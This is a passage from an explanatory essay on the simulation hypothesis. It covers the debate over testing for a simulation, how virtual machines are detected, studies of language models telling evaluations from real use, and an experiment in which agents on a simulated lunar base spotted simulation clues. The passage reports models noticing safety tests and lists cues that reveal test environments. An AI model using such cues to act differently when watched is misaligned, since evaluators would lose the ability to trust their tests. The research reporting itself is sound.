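Bostrom's pop-up window would come from a builder who wants the inhabitants to know they are simulated. He also imagines the simulators bringing someone up into their own level of reality. Suppose that 100 of the example's 2,000 simulated agents have a builder who always shows them such a window before adulthood. An adult who has never seen one should lower her confidence that she is simulated from 20% to 19.2%. If only one in a million of the other agents sees a convincing window because of a hallucination or prank, an adult who does see one should be more than 99.9% confident. The small chance of very strong evidence for simulation balances the large chance of weak evidence against it, as the rule requires.

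Physicists have the best chance of detecting a simulation if its builder doesn't care whether they do, since such a builder has no reason to fake their readings or to react if they succeed.

### Whether it is dangerous to look

Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that physicists should not test whether we live in a simulation. A test that finds nothing gives only weak evidence against simulation, and a test that finds something may lead the builder to end the world. He compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, which he calls the boring result, you have weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does fire, you have proof that it was loaded, but you are dead. Edge (2024), in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes Greene's summary from a 2019 New York Times article, that the results "will be interesting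 only when they are dangerous".

Greene expects a shutdown because, as Bostrom reports, a discovery could ruin a simulation meant to show how unsimulated people behave. To learn what caused the First World War, for example, a builder would have to run a very large number of worlds with slightly different beginnings and look for trends. Data from a world whose inhabitants had found out they were simulated would be unreliable. The builder could try to repair that world, but large repairs would spoil the data too. Programmers today usually find it simpler and safer to stop a faulty program and restart it, though Greene accepts that advanced builders may work differently.

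He makes an exception for builders who want to study what happens when people find out they are simulated. He also thinks a builder might reward the discovery, but knows of nobody who has seriously defended the tests for that reason.

Some algebra shows why the argument is hard to dismiss by saying that the tests will probably find nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a test reveals a simulation, and *s* the probability that the builder then ends the world. Let *K* be the value of the knowledge and *L* the loss if the world ends. Ignoring the small value of a boring result, the test is worth running if

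*pK* > *psL*, which simplifies to *K* > *sL*.

The probability of success, *p*, cancels out, because a test that is unlikely to succeed is also unlikely to do harm. If *s* is 1%, the knowledge has to be worth more than a hundredth of everything we would lose. Greene denies that this is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. His argument uses only finite values, so it depends on how large *s*, *K* and *L* are, which is a matter of ordinary disagreement.

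Greene is less convincing when he claims that an abnormal observation would prove that we are simulated. He reasons that it would be either a true observation of a simulated world or an illusion that the program created, so we are simulated either way. He leaves out instrument errors and unfamiliar physics in an unsimulated world, which scientists would consider first. People might therefore argue for decades about a strange result, and a builder watching for a change in their behaviour might see very little.

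Bostrom partly agrees with Greene. He thinks we should probably not run an experiment that could give clear evidence either way, but he doubts that anyone can design one, because the simulators could fake the result. He thinks trying to hack the simulation is foolish because it can't work, and would be more foolish if it could, like trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together.

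Both philosophers exempt philosophical arguments, including Bostrom's own, from the warning. Unsimulated civilisations would think of the same arguments, so thinking about them doesn't make a simulated world diverge from an unsimulated one. For the same reason, thinking about simulation isn't evidence of being simulated.

In *Don't Fear The Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the newspaper article. A builder can't react to a discovery without watching for it, and Alexander argues that anyone able to simulate a planet could also watch and understand everything that happens on it. Such a builder would probably follow the news, so it would know about the experiments years in advance and could correct the flaw or make the equipment give the wrong reading.

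Alexander adds that the builder has probably run thousands or millions of worlds, and that we can't be the first to think of these tests. Unsimulated civilisations presumably also wonder whether they are simulated, so a faithful simulation has to include people who wonder about it. This shows that builders would expect tests, but not that they would tolerate a successful one, since an unsimulated civilisation running the same experiment could get a false alarm but has no builder to discover.

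His main objection is that Greene's builder has to be watchful enough to notice the discovery but not capable enough to prevent it. Such a builder is possible, because searching the news for an announcement is much easier than foreseeing every experiment that might lead to one. But after noticing the discovery, the builder could still go back and remove the flaw. Turchin and colleagues allow for this when they say that undeniable glitches would defeat the purpose of a simulation unless the builder rewound and corrected it.

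One of Alexander's readers doubts that the builder would be watching. He ran hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and had to scrap most of them. A builder like him might have a few automatic checks, such as whether giraffes had become the dominant species, and would look at the output a day or two after the run finished. The inhabitants could discover that they were simulated and carry on undisturbed. Alexander would say that a civilisation able to simulate billions of people has no reason to be so careless, because its labour would cost almost nothing.

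Not looking for evidence of a simulation could also be dangerous. Edge reports an argument by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham that builders may be more interested in worlds whose inhabitants discover they are simulated, and might even end worlds where that seems unlikely to happen. If this is as probable as the reaction Greene fears, the two risks cancel out. Nobody has a good way to estimate either probability, so Greene's argument gives a reason for caution only to someone who already thinks most builders want to stay hidden.

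### Missing witnesses

If builders erase memories or end worlds, the agents who remain are not a fair sample of those who started. Suppose careless builders in the register example remove the report and everyone's memory of it in nine out of ten cases. Of the 300 agents in their worlds who had a report, 270 now believe they had none. An empty register then lowers the probability of simulation only from 20% to 19.8%. A surviving report raises it to about 35% instead of 80%, because most surviving reports are now mistakes or frauds.

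Suppose instead that careless builders immediately end every world in which a report appears. The 300 agents are gone, but the agents with an empty register are the same 9,606 as before, so an agent that was 20% confident at the start of the year should still drop to 17.6%.

The agent's confidence that it is simulated should not drop if its 20% was an estimate of the share of simulated agents among those alive at the end of the year. That estimate already leaves out the worlds that builders have ended. Of 10,000 surviving agents, 600 would have careless builders, and all 600 would have an empty register, because a careless builder ends any world whose register contains a report. Finding an empty register would leave the agent's confidence at almost exactly 20%. Finding a report, which would rule out a careless builder, would lower its confidence to about 15%.

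Bostrom's trilemma compares the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people with experiences like ours. If "experiences like ours" includes living in a world without obvious glitches, the comparison already excludes worlds with obvious glitches. Someone who takes her starting probability from this comparison and then lowers it because she has seen no glitches would be counting the same evidence twice.

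## What programs and AI agents have detected about the systems that run them

Nobody knows how often glitches occur in simulated worlds with people in them, or how often people in unsimulated worlds report glitches by mistake. Researchers can measure both for software agents, because they build the agents' environments.

Computer scientists have studied whether an ordinary program can tell if it is running on a physical computer or an imitation of one. More recently, AI researchers have studied whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can tell a test from real use.

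### Computers imitated in software

A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. A program called the hypervisor runs on a physical computer and creates the virtual machine. The operating system installed on the virtual machine, called the guest, runs as if it had a computer to itself. The hypervisor is in much the same position as the builder of a simulated world, because it can read the guest's memory and controls most of what the guest receives.

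The standard definition of a virtual machine dates from 1974. It requires the hypervisor to keep control of the memory and devices, and to let most instructions run directly on the physical processor so that programs lose little speed. Any program must also have the same effect in the virtual machine as on the physical one, except that it may have fewer resources, such as less memory, and its operations may take a different amount of time. A program that measured resources or time might therefore detect even a hypervisor that met the definition.

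Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) surveyed the differences between physical and virtual machines in *Compatibility is Not Transparency*. They concluded that hiding a virtual machine from a determined program inside it is fundamentally infeasible, and impractical because it would slow the machine and take too much engineering work. They found differences in resources and timing, and also found that virtual hardware often behaves differently from real hardware in ways that affect hardly any software. A virtual machine may even combine components that no manufacturer would sell together. Hypervisor makers could remove many of these differences one by one, but their customers want speed and mostly don't care whether a program can detect the virtual machine.

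This conclusion covers only hypervisors that hide passively. Garfinkel and colleagues exclude those that change the guest's code to disable a test, because such a hypervisor could disable only tests it had been programmed to recognize. This is a fair assumption about a hypervisor, which has access to the guest's memory but no intelligence. A builder who could read a program and work out what it was about to check could disable new tests too.

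In *On the impossibility of detecting Virtual Machine monitors*, Gueron and Seifert (2009) proved that, under a classical model of virtual machines, no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a program is running in one. This does not contradict the findings of Garfinkel and colleagues, who examined hypervisors that people actually use, because a test that sometimes fails can still recognise those.

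*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) defines a perfect hypervisor as one that preserves the behaviour of every program exactly and adds no delay or other overhead. It argues that no program could detect a perfect hypervisor, but that one cannot exist on a finite machine. For example, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot give a guest all 16 if the hypervisor needs some of them, but a computer with 32 gigabytes can give it 16. The theorem is therefore a problem for a builder whose machine is no larger than the one it imitates, but it doesn't show that a builder with a larger and faster machine would fail.

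### Why timing tests need an outside clock

A hypervisor that slows the guest down can also slow the guest's clock, so a timing test works only if the guest has another clock that the hypervisor doesn't control. Suppose the guest performs two operations. The first runs directly on the processor at normal speed. The second takes ten times longer than normal because the hypervisor has to step in each time. To hide the delay, the hypervisor runs the guest's clock at a tenth of its normal speed.

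| Operation | Time on a physical machine | True time in the virtual machine | Time on the guest's slowed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond |
| Second | 100 nanoseconds | 1,000 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds |

The second operation now looks normal, but the first looks ten times too fast. The guest can therefore use the first operation as a clock that the hypervisor doesn't control. The hypervisor could delay that operation too, but it would have to do the same for everything else in the machine that takes time. Eventually it would have to simulate the whole computer step by step. Garfinkel and colleagues say this makes the computer about 25,000 times slower, so one second for the guest would take almost seven hours.

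Even this would not be enough if the guest had a network connection, because almost any message from outside can serve as a clock. The longer the hypervisor takes to keep what the guest sees consistent, the further the guest's clock falls behind outside clocks.

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues slowed a guest's clocks to find out how software would behave on networks faster than any that existed. If one second passes for the guest while ten pass outside, data that arrive at one gigabit per second seem to arrive at ten. The core of the change took fewer than 200 lines of code. The researchers could also lengthen network delays to match. But they did not slow the hypervisor's handling of the data or the computer at the other end of the connection, and either could distort the times the guest measured.

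An agent whose entire world runs on the builder's machine has no outside computer to time its world against. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard pointed out that nobody inside could notice a delay that slowed everything in the same proportion. A timing test could therefore detect the simulation only if the builder slowed some processes more than others.

The agent would also have to know the right proportions. A programmer can look up how long each operation takes on a physical processor and learn that the second should take 10 times as long as the first. An agent that had always run in the virtual machine would find that it took 100 times as long, and would assume that this was how computers worked.

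A brain in a vat is in a better position to notice a slow simulation, because its neurons are outside the machine and run at their own speed. If the machine took seven hours to compute each second of the brain's surroundings, the world would seem to have almost stopped.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

Developers test language models with standard sets of questions and tasks, called benchmarks. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell such a test from real use. It overlaps with the ability to detect a simulation, because many tests place the model in an imitated environment. The two differ when a test uses a real company's paperwork, or when a real user asks the model to act in an invented world. Researchers know which conversations were tests, so they can check whether the model was right.

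*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real conversations, which Needham and colleagues published in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources, showed them to nine leading models, and asked whether each transcript came from a test.

The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent used tools to carry out a task.

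Li and colleagues tested newer models on 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for one model. Li and colleagues instead wrote or adapted 20 questions and searched for the best combination of up to five for each model. Some questions asked directly whether the conversation was a test, while others were less direct, such as one asking whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone.

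The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The top score, by Claude Opus 4.6, is not directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025 because the transcripts and questions had changed.

A model can have a high AUROC and still raise false alarms often. Suppose it answers "test" to two out of five questions about every real conversation and to four out of five about every test. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but 40% of its answers about real conversations are wrong.

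In a side experiment, Li and colleagues asked six models two questions about real coding sessions. About half of the answers were "test". Elsewhere in the study, three of the strongest models gave that answer more than 83% of the time for a group of benchmarks. If 83% and 50% were the hit and false-alarm rates of a single question, the answer "test" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the probability that a session is a test from 50% to 62%. The two figures come from different questions and models, so this calculation is only rough, but it shows how weak one such answer could be as evidence.

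Part of the problem may be that asking a model about tests makes it more likely to answer "test". This would not affect the AUROC if it raised the scores of tests and real conversations equally, but Li and colleagues cannot rule out that it raises some scores more than others.

The models' scores also depended on which AI model had written the replies in a transcript. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, though it should have accounted for none, since all these conversations were real. All the models in the side experiment rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect. A detector can therefore seem better or worse than it is because the tests and the real conversations in a sample happen to differ in some irrelevant way.

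The answers also depended on the wording of the question. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but it answered "test" about 90% of the time or more when asked where the same conversations came from. Both answers are reasonable if a benchmark consists of useful work. An agent's answer about whether its world is "real" could also depend on how the question is worded.

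Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They add that this limit depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What models mention without being asked

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) counted how often models bring up being tested without being asked about it. They gave six freely available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each. Another model rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3, with instructions to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

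All of these prompts came from a test, yet between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's responses scored 0. Nearly all the others scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous sign.

To find out whether the models detected the difference without mentioning it, Heidari and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, the user was identified as real in one prompt and as an AI evaluator in the other. Heidari's team averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts, which gave them a direction from real use to testing. They could then measure where any new prompt fell along it.

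In every model, this measure separated real chats from the honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer (a stage of the model's processing). The result depends on picking the best layer, and in some layers the measure did worse than chance. Real chats also differ from benchmark questions in subject and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences, though a check with random directions suggested that it did not respond to just any difference between the prompts.

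The prompts that a model's internal state most strongly marked as tests were mostly not the ones that led it to mention testing. The correlation between this internal signal and mentions of testing was never above 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards the testing end, the model usually became more likely to talk about being tested, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

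Some models mention testing far more often. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in one group of safety tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training. Because these rates vary so much, counting unprompted remarks is a poor way to measure how many models have recognised a test.

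### A simulated base on the Moon

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) describes AI agents operating a simulated lunar base. The base ran on BioSim, a life-support simulator that grew out of NASA research. Habdank wanted the agents to treat the base as real, but in early runs they inferred that it was a simulation. Their reports showed which faults had led them to this conclusion, and he corrected each one.

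| What gave the simulation away | What Habdank changed |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start because nothing had run yet | He ran the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over |
| Sensor timestamps counted up from zero | He used realistic calendar dates |
| The crew had placeholder names | He gave them the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in a row showed the same time | He made the clock advance a little whenever the agent used a tool |
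| Sensor names and reporting conventions matched BioSim's | He renamed the sensors and hid the conventions |
| Crew members briefly vanished, and some units disagreed with the controls | He corrected the errors |

The vanishing crew members were glitches that broke the laws of nature, but most of the other clues were physically possible. Real equipment also reads zero before anyone switches it on, and a timestamp that starts from zero is odd only to someone who expects a date. One agent identified BioSim by its conventions, but only because it already knew something about the program.

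The frozen clock is a small example of a timing test. The agent had no clock of its own, but it knew that it had taken one reading after the other, which was enough to show that the displayed time was wrong.

After the corrections, the agents stopped describing the base as a simulation in their reports. In 672 runs, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three reports, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of them. Some of the models also produced a record of their reasoning, and Habdank writes that these records differed from the reports on this point. He concludes that the corrections changed what the agents reported but cannot guarantee that the agents took the base to be real.

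How much we can infer from the agent's silence depends on how often it would mention the simulation if it had recognised it. If it would do so in half of its reports, 672 runs without a mention would be strong evidence that recognition was rare. But if it would never do so, because the reports were supposed to be about air and water, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so even 672 such runs would be no evidence either way.

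### From software agents to a lifelong simulation

These cases show that an agent can sometimes discover something about the system that runs it. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent could discover if its builder were more capable than the agent and had always controlled its world.

The builders in these cases had limited budgets, and most didn't try hard to hide what they had built. Hypervisor makers put speed first. Benchmark writers mainly want to measure a skill, and a list of exam questions is easy to recognize. Habdank did try to hide the simulation, and removed the clues that the agents had reported. The newer models' higher scores therefore don't show that agents will outpace builders who make a serious effort to hide.

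The builders did have one great advantage in their access to the agents. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people can run many copies of an AI agent, erase its memory and inspect its source code. Habdank could fix a fault and start again with an agent that had never seen it, much like the rewinding that Bostrom describes. But he found the faults by reading the agents' reports. Access to an agent helps a builder anticipate suspicion only if the builder can understand what is inside it, and nobody can yet use a language model's internal numbers to identify everything it has registered.

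The agents had an advantage over a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation, because language models learn from an enormous amount of text written in the outside world. They have read about power stations, calendars and examinations, and can compare their surroundings with what they have read. Heidari and colleagues found that two models could distinguish test prompts from real ones to some extent after learning from text alone, before any training to follow instructions.

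An agent simulated from birth would know only the simulation. If every machine it had seen had started from zero, it would not find a cold start suspicious. Humans are in a similar position. Cosmologists count time from the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, and nobody can compare our universe with an unsimulated one to see whether starting from zero is unusual. Without outside knowledge, an agent could still notice contradictions, such as a crew member who disappears and comes back. It could also look for the structural signs that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as whether its world has room for the computer that runs it. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could detect such signs.

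A closer comparison would need an agent that had learned everything inside one artificial world, with no text or clock from outside. Researchers could plant flaws in some copies of that world and leave others unchanged, then compare how often the agent reported a flaw in each group. They would learn how well such an agent detects human mistakes, but not how many mistakes a builder much more intelligent than a human would make.
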